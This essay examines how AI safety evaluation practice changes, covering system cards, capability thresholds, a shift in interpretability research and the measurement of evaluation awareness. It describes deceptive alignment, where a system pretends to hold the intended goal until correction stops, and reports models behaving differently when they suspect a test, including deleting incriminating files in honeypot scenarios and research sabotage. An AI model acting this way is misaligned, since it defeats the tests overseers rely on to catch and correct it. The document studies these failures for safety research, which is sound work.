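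Developers who face much the same disputes have settled on very different routines. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 ran to 244 pages, longer than either the laws or the science require. In *GPT 5.5: The System Card*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's equivalent stingy by comparison.

### Staff and AI agents

Hiring people to run a kind of test can make it permanent. Around the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a new team, Takeoff Intel, to evaluate particular capabilities. An existing team that specialises in finding faults in alignment work reviewed its conclusions before they went to the official responsible for the scaling policy. People whose job is to measure a capability will measure it again for the next model, and colleagues will be waiting for the result. To change the test, a critic of its method would have to persuade the managers who assign the work as well as the person who does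 the measuring.

AI agents make this kind of repetition easier. Mowshowitz says Claude did most of the evaluation of Opus 4.6, and the alignment chapter for Opus 5 includes Claude's own review of the assessment. The agents are also getting faster. One early user had Opus 5.5 check and repair a 200,000-line program in less than three hours, compared with more than 20 hours for Opus 5.

Delegating work to AI agents affects which tests people choose. An agent can run a test once somebody has specified the task and how to score it, but deciding whether the scenario resembles anything that could happen outside the laboratory is harder to delegate. As agents improve, an evaluator could run ten times as many scored scenarios in a week and spend no more time on that question, or she could use the hours saved to consider it more carefully. These cases don't show which is more common.

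### Two system cards compared

The cards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 show how much of this work carries over from one release to the next. The table matches the tests and assessments in the July card with those that Anthropic reported for Opus 5.5 in the summary of *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) and in its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Two other sources fill gaps. *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表* (2026), from the Japanese outlet Mynavi News, gives the benchmark names, and Mowshowitz's *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5: Model Welfare* identifies the section on the model's view of its constitution.

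| Area | In July and again in September | Count | New in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and overall risk | CB-1; CB-2; automation of AI research; alignment risk | 4 | METR's tests of AI research ability |
| Cybersecurity | Capability tests; resistance of safeguards to attack | 2 | |
| Requests and conversations | Single harmful requests; harmless requests; longer conversations; child safety; mental health; political even-handedness; election integrity | 7 | |
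| Agents | Misuse of the coding tool; misuse of computer control; influence campaigns; hidden malicious instructions | 4 | |
| Alignment and welfare | Automated behavioural audit; the model's view of its constitution | 2 | Longer tasks; impossible tasks; scenarios modelled on real incidents |
| Capability benchmarks | GDPval-AA; AutomationBench | 2 | Terminal-Bench 4.0; Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 |

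Anthropic therefore carried over at least 21 tests and assessments and added at least six. The true numbers may be higher because some entries, such as the cybersecurity tests, are whole groups, and the July card has sections on about 40 capability benchmarks, far more than a company mentions at a launch. The comparison cannot show how many tests Anthropic dropped, because a benchmark missing from a summary may still be in the card. It also cannot show how many of the 21 changed in detail. GDPval-AA, for instance, is at version 2.1 in September, but the July heading has no version number.

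Anthropic says little about why it made the additions. It says the new alignment tests broaden its coverage and concedes that the testing still has limits. The phrase "modeled on real incidents" comes close to an explanation, and those incidents are evidence for the results-first view. Anthropic mentions the outside testers, METR and a company called Frontier Design, right after noting that this was its first release since it called for pacing the frontier. The order suggests a motive, but Anthropic doesn't state one. Terminal-Bench 4.0 measures long tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, the kind of work Anthropic was advertising, but the company gives no methodological reason for choosing it.

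Some conclusions changed although the assessments stayed in place. Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low. For Opus 5.5, it wrote that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low and referred readers to its August risk report. It also gave Opus 5.5 the stricter biological safeguards of the Fable models, whereas Opus 5 had kept those of Opus 4.8. In July Anthropic said its risk evaluations followed the scaling policy, and in September it added the legal compliance framework, but evaluators could have done the same work under either description.

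New tests can become routine quickly. In July Anthropic introduced a set of longer conversations to test how a model handles elections. By September it was reporting election integrity alongside its other standard evaluations. The result was slightly lower than before, but within the margin of error.

Continuity over sixty days would be unremarkable in most fields, but the pattern extends beyond these two cards. *System Card: Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) and *System Card: Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), from May and June, also open with the scaling policy's questions about automated research and misalignment. Mowshowitz now skips the cards' introductions because they do not change.

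Benchmark reporting is the clearest example of a routine that continued after a company conceded a methodological weakness in it. Mynavi News reports that, at the launch of Opus 5.5, Anthropic said small differences in score between leading models no longer reliably match differences in real use. Anthropic published the scores anyway, including a lead of 8.5 points over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Customers expect the numbers and competitors publish theirs, so a company would gain little by stopping.

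### Old debates inside tests and thresholds

All this seems to favour the independence view, but a threshold or a set of tests may be the outcome of an earlier debate. If so, the evaluator who fills in the CB-2 section doesn't need to argue about how to measure danger because she is applying the answer other people reached when they argued about it. Whether this counts against the independence view depends on where the threshold came from.

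CB-2 goes back to a disagreement in 2023 about how to respond to dangers that nobody had yet observed. ARC Evals, the group that became METR, proposed responsible scaling policies, under which a company commits in advance to stop or add protections if tests reveal certain capabilities. ARC Evals hoped the proposal would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. The two groups could agree on what to do if a test found a danger, even if they disagreed about how likely it was.

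Under its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic judged a model partly by whether access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a world without language models. This standard leads to uplift trials, which compare people with and without the model, rather than tests that count the model's correct answers. A model that only repeats what is in a library book will look dangerous on a test that counts correct answers, but not in an uplift trial.

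In March 2025 Anthropic added a higher threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, for instance by designing new weapons. This threshold is the closest predecessor of CB-2. By early 2026 the corresponding threshold covered models that could significantly help threat actors in general. Anthropic then narrowed it, in version 3.3 of the policy, to models that could substitute for scarce, world-leading experts. *Risk Report: August 2026* lists updated thresholds for both novel weapons and automated AI research among the changes since Anthropic's previous report.

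Mowshowitz argues that the new wording makes CB-2 strictly harder for a model to reach. He also objects that it assumes a lack of top experts is the only barrier that matters, when several smaller barriers may together stop an attacker. He noticed that Anthropic described the change as a revision in its policy but as a clarification in the card for Opus 4.8. The difference matters because a clarification would leave earlier judgments comparable with later ones.

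The wording affected the September card, in which Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2 partly because its weaknesses limited its ability to substitute for scarce expertise. A model with the same weaknesses might still be a significant help to a capable team, which was the earlier standard. An evaluator under that standard would have looked for different evidence, such as how much time a team saved.

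The reply is partly right about CB-2. The 2023 debate probably explains why Anthropic has a threshold at all and why the first one involved a comparison. It is less likely to explain why evaluators study biological weapons, since Anthropic had described months of biology testing with outside experts before it published the policy. There is no evidence that an argument among researchers prompted the 2026 rewording. Models were approaching the old threshold, which gave the company reason both to examine it more closely and to move it.

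Benchmarks have a similar origin. In 1969 the engineer John Pierce attacked speech recognition research as unscientific, and American funding for it dried up. The linguist Mark Liberman, who took part in the later DARPA programmes, has described their shared tasks and fixed measures as a response to that kind of criticism. They protected a sceptical funder against impressive demonstrations that led nowhere. In Koch and Peterson's history, researchers could stop arguing about what counted as progress because a funder had imposed one side's answer, which fits poorly with a simple version of the independence view. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* says DARPA's framework helped move the field from hand-written logical rules to machine learning.

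A smaller example may be emerging in the system cards. The alignment chapter for Opus 5 has a section of white-box analyses, which examine the model's internal activity to help judge how reliable the assessment is. Researchers who distrust purely behavioural tests had long argued for such checks. But the Sonnet 4.5 result also gave Anthropic a practical reason to run them, and readers cannot tell from the section alone whether the argument or the result led Anthropic to do so.

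Other causes of routine, such as METR's ten business days and the three weeks between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did not come from arguments about the nature of evidence. The price of tokens fell for technical and commercial reasons. These limits would remain even if every methodological dispute in the field ended.

A settled threshold also spares evaluators arguments only while models stay well short of it. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. METR later estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a newer internal model, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2: The System Card*, Mowshowitz considers that model close enough to Mythos 5.2 to make untenable Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not cross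 the threshold. If the true factor were 1.2, evaluators could report that the model fell short without agreeing on how to measure the pace of research, but at 1.9, a team that counts finished experiments and a team that counts improvements in the next model could reach opposite conclusions from the same month of work.

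## The view that debates decide which projects are run

According to the agenda view, methodological debates have their effect when research teams choose what to study. These teams have more freedom to choose than evaluators who test a new model every few weeks, who inherit most of their tasks. A team might argue for a few days about what counts as progress, and the outcome could determine what its members do for the next year.

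Google DeepMind's interpretability team is the strongest case for this view. It changed how it chose projects in 2025, and it published its goals and reasons at each stage.

### What the team worked on in 2024

In an April 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each has a meaning people can understand. Researchers wanted this because a single number inside a language model usually helps represent many unrelated concepts.

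The autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activity of a larger one. It takes the list of numbers x that the model computes at one point in a text and assigns a strength fᵢ to each feature. It then rebuilds the list by adding up the features' directions dᵢ and a constant b:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training is meant to keep both the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² and the number of features with a strength above zero low. The two goals conflict because a sum of many features can match the original more closely than a sum of few.

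If this worked perfectly, a researcher could take any activity inside a model and read off the concepts in it, including ones she hadn't thought to look for. But nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the features with, so the team scored its autoencoders on how well they reconstructed the activity at a given sparsity. Suppose two autoencoders each use 50 features per word. When researchers replace the model's real activity with the first one's reconstruction, the model keeps 90% of its ability to predict text. With the second one's, it keeps 93%. The second autoencoder scores higher, and the researchers then look for a design that keeps 95%.

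*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, all members of the team, describes one improvement of this kind. Some features were active on a large share of the text and didn't seem to mean anything in particular. The usual penalty did not prevent this because it depends only on the sum of pᵢ, the share of text on which each feature is active. Two features with shares of 50% and 0% receive the same total penalty as two with 25% each. The team added a term for the squares of the shares, so that the penalty became, in effect, the sum of pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/p₀), where p₀ sets the point at which it starts to rise steeply. With p₀ at 10%, the penalty is 3.0 for the first pair and 1.75 for the second, so training now avoids the very frequent feature. The change removed most such features but made reconstruction slightly worse.

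This work was competent, and its metrics improved. But in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024. The team could not say what a better but still imperfect reconstruction would allow anyone to do.

### The results of March 2025

Smith and colleagues then tried a different kind of test. They reasoned that autoencoders should already make something new possible if they were ever going to help with ambitious goals. The team looked for a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability, and chose detecting harmful intent in user prompts to the model Gemma 2 9B. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safety training.

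They compared two kinds of probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. A linear probe multiplies every number in the activity by a weight and adds up the results. A sparse probe does the same with only a few of the autoencoder's features. The team expected the linear probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompts but thought the sparse probe might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

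The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 examples and checked them on 1,014 more of the same kind. They then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. To make the task harder, they included harmless requests about alarming text, such as a request to repeat it in capital letters.

They scored the linear probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. It scored 1.0 on the training data, 1.0 on the check and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features fitted the data and passed the check, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had hoped it would do better. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed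 only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions. These scored only about 0.002 lower on the familiar check than probes trained on the original activity, but up to 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts, so the autoencoder apparently discarded information needed for the task.

The team acknowledged that the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. One autoencoder feature had responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only their harmless examples contained questions. Correcting the data also helped the linear probe. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda, found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simple alternatives did about as well at spotting such flaws.

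The failure is also hard to interpret. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect autoencoder could do worse. The team admitted it was confused about this. It called its results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify a change of direction. Together with other groups' negative results on probing, making models forget information and steering their behaviour, they led the team to give autoencoder research a lower priority. It planned to look instead at how training changes a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason before they answer.

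A defender of the agenda view would point out that the results counted against sparse autoencoders only for people who had already decided to judge them by their usefulness. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* notes that newer designs were still improving on the earlier measure, reconstruction scores, but suggests that those scores may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the team doubts that it could have reached its conclusion with any confidence without such tasks. The team had changed its mind about what counts as evidence before it ran the decisive experiment, and would otherwise have had little reason to run it.

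The team also says that other people's arguments influenced it. It thanks several researchers who made its points before it did, and says that Rohin Shah, a colleague at Google DeepMind, was right about many of them well before the rest of the team. This is better evidence than a citation, because the team is admitting that it was slow. It also raises the question of why the same arguments had not persuaded the team sooner.

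### How the working week changed

In July 2025 Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of interpretability was probably dead. He had once given the field a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now gave it a high chance of being a medium big deal. The team published its new method on 1 December.

A project now starts with a goal that matters for making artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people) go well. The team calls this goal a North Star. One example is to stop future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Researchers can't test future models, so they choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. In this example, they might try to suppress the difference in a current model that behaves differently in tests. They have to ask whether success on the proxy task would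 change their minds about the goal. On a poor proxy task, a lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it is going to lie could get a perfect score and still miss models that lie without writing this.

They then try the methods that take the least work. These include prompts, written reasoning, probes and steering, which adds a pattern to the model's internal activity or subtracts one from it. They design something new only if these fail. The team cites Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked best, despite the effort the field had put into autoencoders.

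Under this method, a researcher can explore an interesting model out of curiosity, without a proxy task, for about two weeks, or longer if experiments are slow. She should stop every few days to ask what the big idea is. At the end she looks for an objective test of what she thinks she has found. If she can't find one, she can extend the time once, and should then move on. The team also advises against very small models such as GPT-2 Small, because their quirks may not carry over to advanced ones. This rules out much of what interpretability researchers used to work on, unless the researcher has an especially good argument for using such a model.

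Two projects the team supervised show how this works. In one, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to control what a model learns when its training data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove. As a proxy task, they put such a cue in every training example and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the unwanted concept from the model's internal activity during training.

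Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin began with the looser question of how a reasoning model differs from the base model it was trained from. They compared the models' predictions word by word and found that the large differences were mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. The base model could also reconsider if given the word, but it was bad at timing this on its own. To test this explanation, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

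Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, the team's list of its posts, gives a rough check on whether the new method lasted. The list has five new posts from mid-2026, which cover evaluation awareness, AI agents that compare models, and the effects of different kinds of training. None mentions sparse autoencoders in its title. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team took a version of Gemini that had only learned to predict text and trained it on example answers. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, these two stages seemed to account for most of Gemini's safety-related properties, and later training on scores seemed to add little. The team then considered seven explanations for why removing bad examples from the data often works surprisingly poorly, using traits such as negative emotion and confusion about the date, in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties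 Fail?*

Neither question is about reverse engineering a network. By then the team had also dropped the word "mechanistic" from its name, which matters because its work had changed too.

The change also affected hiring. Google DeepMind's job advertisement, *The GDM AGI Safety+Alignment Team is Hiring for Applied Interpretability Research*, announced a new group that would use models' internal activity to make the company's products safer. The advertisement comes before the negative results in the team's list, so the company was already moving towards practical uses when it published those results. It also continued some work on autoencoders, and released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of them for other researchers to use, three weeks after the team announced its new method.

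### Objections to the new method

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, replied in the comments on the announcement. He thinks planning for impact steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity and a drive to find deep truths. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had invented it, and a rule that work should pay off within ten years might have led him to study something else. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* partly supports this with evidence from within AI. It lists improvements that grew out of attempts to understand networks. For example, the inventors of a 2013 method for seeing what an image classifier responds to used it to build a record-setting classifier.

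The team had anticipated the objection and conceded that it might be right. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do. They reply that many researchers prefer such work anyway, so the field probably has too much of it, and one more person would do more good elsewhere. They also point out that it is hard to tell whether a researcher who perseveres for months is on the way to a major discovery or wasting her time.

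Shah replied to Ngo that most progress in the world comes from piecemeal work, and that many people think such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Their disagreement then narrowed. Ngo explained that most of his criticism was aimed at other parts of AI safety, and that he considers interpretability one of the few areas that seem robustly good. He doubts that engineering without a principled understanding reliably improves things, because it can also do harm. Shah thinks that any part of the field, including the scientific part, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but that piecemeal work does a lot of good on average. Another commenter added that curiosity had also driven most of the progress that made AI dangerous.

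Newton is a weak example because citing him leaves out everyone whose curiosity led nowhere. But Ngo is right that a two-week check will eliminate some good projects. Whether it eliminates more bad projects than good ones depends on the researchers' judgment, and nobody has measured that.

The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that the pragmatic method combines the disadvantages of two others. It describes two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and one for improving a chosen metric, such as how often the model deceives. Looking inside models takes extra work, but under the pragmatic method, researchers who do it compete on the second scoreboard against people who don't. It argues that projects then survive because they beat simple methods, whether or not anyone learned anything, and that people eventually recognise only "the metric moved" as progress. The author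 would prefer researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

The announcement contains a partial answer, which is that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one study, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it without being told what it was. Making a surprising prediction about a model and then testing it would also count. But the team admits in a footnote that the hidden-goal exercise was flawed because the investigators had access to the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, and could solve much of the problem by searching it well. This is close to the problem raised in the essay, that people can pass a task meant to measure understanding without having that understanding.

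*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* makes the related point that a researcher can train a probe to detect deception from a few examples without understanding how the model deceives, but may need that understanding to find out whether the probe will work on a kind of deception nobody has seen. The linear probe's score of 0.999 in March 2025 was for harmful requests under two unfamiliar jailbreaks, and is little evidence of how it would do on a third that nobody has invented yet.

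Leo Gao's *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, published four days after the announcement, defends the goal the team had given up. Gao compares understanding a network to using a debugger, which lets programmers watch a program run step by step. Without one, they add messages for the program to print and guess from the output, and they may never notice that their assumptions are wrong. He also expects advanced AI to look very different from current models, which would make it riskier to rely on fixes that nobody understands.

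Gao agrees that researchers need feedback, but he thinks ambitious work already has it. Researchers can test an explanation of a feature by using it to predict when the feature should be active, replacing the real activity with those predictions, and checking whether the model still works. They can test a circuit by disabling everything outside it. Every existing technique fails the strictest versions of these tests, so the field has plenty of room to improve. Gao thinks the problem is incentives. A researcher who explains an old behaviour more rigorously has a result that looks no more impressive than the earlier one, and he wants the field to reward the added rigour.

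A sceptical commenter replied that no person could hold all the details of an advanced model in mind, and that even a complete answer to one question requires knowing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. If Gao would settle for answers that were only more reliable than those from other methods, the commenter saw no reason to call the programme ambitious. The Google DeepMind team considers ambitious work one of several reasonable bets, but thinks researchers should judge it by what it helps them do. The team also sees no sign that models built to be readable will become cheap enough to compete with the most advanced ones.

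Gao and the team therefore disagree more about which measure of progress to trust than about whether to measure it. Suppose a researcher finds a circuit half the size of the previous one for the same behaviour. By Gao's standard, she has made progress and should look for an even smaller circuit, but the team's standard requires her to first find something that the smaller circuit lets her do.

### Teams that knew the same results

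The best evidence for the agenda view is that researchers who knew the same results went on to do different things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) lists the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders among the field's unsolved problems. Its many authors include Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, as well as Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind. Lindsey also commented on drafts of both the Google DeepMind announcement and Gao's essay, so he knew the arguments.

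| Researchers | What they work on | How they judge progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda's team, Google DeepMind | Why Gemini behaves as it does; cheap monitoring; evaluation awareness | Success on a proxy task, compared with simple methods |
| Lindsey's team, Anthropic | Open questions about new models | Understanding first, with an objective task as a final check |
| Gao and colleagues, OpenAI | Small models that they build to be readable | The size of a circuit, and whether it works without the rest of the model |

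*A pragmatic vision for interpretability* summarises the approach Lindsey described to the Google DeepMind team. His team of five takes an interesting question and tries whatever comes to mind until it has an answer. He finds objective tasks useful at the end but not very helpful along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. One project began with the question of what the Assistant is, meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two without a definite goal before they found a pattern of activity that seemed to correspond to it. They turned to practical questions, such as whether strengthening the pattern would make the model harder to jailbreak, only after finding it. A two-week limit with one two-week extension would have stopped them after four weeks, possibly before they found anything.

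Anthropic's work in 2026 is harder to place on one side. In May it announced natural language autoencoders, for which it trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* treats the announcement as notable because the method offers so little of what ambitious researchers want. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of the activity led to a given explanation, and that the explanation may describe something that isn't there. Gao, however, counts Anthropic's circuit tracing, which follows how features influence one another inside a model, as ambitious work that gives up some rigour to handle larger models.

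Google DeepMind's team had recommended something very similar to natural language autoencoders five months earlier. *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* (2025), the companion to its announcement, lists training models to describe internal activity in words among the methods the team was most excited about. So the two companies' researchers arrived at a similar project despite their different accounts of how to choose one. The labels also appear less distinct than the essays suggest. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate agenda and names Amodei among the people associated with it, although he is also a prominent supporter of full understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both Nanda and Gao, argues that each side misses something.

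Resources could explain much of the remaining difference. Lindsey's team is often among the first to look inside a new Anthropic model, and it can use training records that outsiders never see. The Google DeepMind team thinks researchers with so much unexplored material are likely to find something interesting wherever they look, so they have less need to give up quickly. It considers this and the good taste in problems of Lindsey's team, taken together, a sound reason to relax its own rules. If so, the two teams may agree about method and apply it in different circumstances.

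But Google DeepMind's researchers have similar advantages. They study Gemini from the inside and have searched its training records for strange behaviour. Access alone doesn't explain why they adopted a two-week limit and Lindsey's team did not, but support from management might. Amodei argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that nobody can stop AI's progress but that people can influence the order in which they build things. A team whose chief executive thinks its subject is urgent can probably spend a month making little progress. Nanda's team says that it has a lot of autonomy and denies that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google. That may well be true, but a team under pressure would have good reason to say the same.

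The teams' evidence also differed slightly. Anthropic researchers tested autoencoder probes on requests related to biological misuse and found a slight advantage for the autoencoders, which Smith and colleagues attribute to differences in the task. A team that got slightly better results in its own experiment would have had less reason to drop the tool.

The comparison shows that the published results left room for more than one reasonable choice, but it can't separate the influence of argument from that of access, management and each team's own experience. The Google DeepMind team's account of how it changed its mind is more useful for that, because the team's members, employer and access to models stayed much the same. However, models became more capable over the same period, which gave the team behaviour to study that had not existed in 2024.

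The new method also affected people outside the company. Nanda's team supervises junior researchers, as it did Venhoff and Arcuschin, and he co-authors papers with researchers at several universities. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compare a model's internal activity before and after training on a narrow subject, and find that simple tools are enough to reveal that subject. A student who learns to do research on a project like this will learn to try simple tools first, even if she never reads the debate about reverse engineering.

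### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an older example of a larger change. MIRI dominated the early field, and its researchers looked for the mathematical principles that would make a very capable AI system safe. At the end of 2020, its leaders said they no longer had enough hope in the research programme they had begun in 2017 to keep focusing on it. In January 2024, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communication would take priority over technical research.

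Bourgon gave two main reasons. MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment research would succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. It also thought ChatGPT had made officials and the public much more willing to discuss the danger. It therefore set out to persuade governments to agree to halt the development of AI more capable than people. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of its leading figures, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

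This changed the staff's occupation, since explaining extinction risk to a legislator's office requires different skills, colleagues and measures of success from proving theorems. The decision was partly methodological, because it depended on whether technical research could achieve MIRI's aim at all. But disappointing research and a political opportunity also contributed, and a forecast about how much time remained may have mattered more than any view about how to do science.

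Not everyone drew the same conclusion from MIRI's record. In his comments on the Google DeepMind announcement, Ngo regrets that Yudkowsky and others have stopped believing in fundamental progress towards understanding intelligence. He still thinks such progress is possible, and worries that younger researchers will give up on it without knowing what it was. Altair still works on agent foundations.

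## The view that results and incidents change practice first

On the results-first view, MIRI's change of course after disappointing results is typical of how research changes. People can agree with an argument for years without changing how they work, but within weeks of a strange test result or a system causing damage, they have new tools and rules. Arguments about method mostly come afterwards, when people want to explain what they have already started doing.

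Evaluation awareness is a good case for this view because both the argument and the measurement have dates.

### From an argument to a routine measurement

In June 2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* set out the argument with a toy example. A robot moves around a small grid. Its designers want it to go to corner A, but training has given it the goal of reaching corner B. The robot will run five times, and the designers correct it only after the first two runs. If it heads for B at once, they correct it, and it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A twice, they find nothing to correct, and it can go to B in the other three runs. A robot that knew all this and cared about later runs would therefore pretend to want A until the corrections stopped.

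An examiner who watched only the first two runs could not tell this robot from one that really wanted A. The paper calls this possibility deceptive alignment and gives three conditions for it. The system must have a goal that extends beyond the current round of training, have some idea of what its trainers are selecting for, and expect the threat of correction to end. Nick Bostrom had already described a "treacherous turn" of this kind in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

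Researchers took some years to start measuring anything related to whether models can tell they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) traces the early work. A 2023 study examined whether models could reason about their own situation, and a 2024 dataset included questions about whether a model could recognise a test. Also in 2024, when Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus look for information in a text, the model remarked unprompted that it might be in a test. In 2025, researchers found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify alignment tests and their purpose.

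By September 2025, measuring evaluation awareness was part of preparing a release. Anthropic gave it a separate section in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared scores across several models. Two outside testers also measured it. In the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios, an early version of the model said it was in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a non-profit, found unambiguous remarks like this in 58% of its cases, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when the Institute asked the model directly whether a situation was a test or real use, it did no better than earlier models. It may have become more likely to say it was being tested without becoming better at recognizing tests.

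The measurement has stayed in later cards. One has a section on monitoring for such remarks during training. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 made significantly more of these remarks than earlier models, but reported only modest effects on behaviour.

The delay from June 2019 to September 2025 was six years and three months, or somewhat less if a developer made the measurement routine earlier. That figure understates the argument's influence, because for much of that time no language model could have done what the paper described. Counted from Claude 3 Opus's remark in 2024, the delay is less than two years. Researchers were also using the 2024 dataset to test models for this ability more than a year before Anthropic reported that the ability was complicating a release. The argument may have influenced which research people did, as the agenda view predicts, while release testing did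 not change until a model gave evaluators a practical problem.

Since then, researchers have begun to argue about how to measure evaluation awareness, which is the order the results-first view predicts. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) offer a tool, compatible with any test written for Inspect, that gives a model records of tests and of real use and checks whether it can tell them apart. They found that the choice of model used to write the real-use records accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the results and could change which model ranked as most aware. A way of asking that worked well on one model could do little better than guessing on another. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines whether the field's measures agree with one another, since some researchers look at a model's internal activity and others at its output.

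### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's system card includes both of the audit's well-known figures, 0% misbehaviour normally and roughly 8% with evaluation awareness suppressed. But both come from a single set of 100 prompts, and the 8% is the largest of many results.

The prompts were honeypots, situations in which a model can misbehave with little apparent chance of being caught. In one, the model works for a company and can delete incriminating files during a maintenance period with no logging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100 and said it suspected a test in more than 80.

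Lindsey's team chose 14 patterns of internal activity that might represent this suspicion. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. The researchers subtracted one pattern at a time and reran the prompts. The model mentioned tests less often whichever pattern they subtracted. It misbehaved 0–5% of the time for most patterns, and 8–9% at the highest. Subtracting ten random features of the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the effect was not simply due to disturbing the model.

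The highest of 14 results is probably partly luck. If every pattern had a true rate of 4% and the 14 runs were independent, at least one run would reach 8% about half the time. The runs were not independent, because the team used the same prompts each time. The experiment is good evidence that suppressing evaluation awareness can cause some misbehaviour, but weaker evidence that the rate is 8%.

The effect also varied between tests:

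| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Misbehaviour, normal model | Misbehaviour, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on both, and far better on sabotage, even with its awareness of being tested suppressed. Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion in *Claude Sonnet 4.5: System Card and Alignment*, because the model had also improved in situations that gave it no clue that they were tests. Anthropic acknowledges that subtracting a pattern may have impaired the model's reasoning, which could explain part of the rise in misbehavior under suppression. In one example, the model deleted the incriminating files without discussing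 whether it should, though models that misbehave without such interference usually do discuss it.

These results changed the evaluators' work. Anthropic called the model's suspicions an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. Its main audit already used a filter to reject some implausible messages from the auditing model, and without the filter the tested model's awareness scores were about 25% higher. For the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of its tests about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. It had reported such results in earlier cards, but Haiku had recognised all three scenarios as tests, and the company no longer trusted them to represent real situations. In 2019, theorists had already given developers a reason to distrust tests like these, but Anthropic withheld the results only after models began to say in their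 answers that they were being tested.

### What changed after the incidents of 2026

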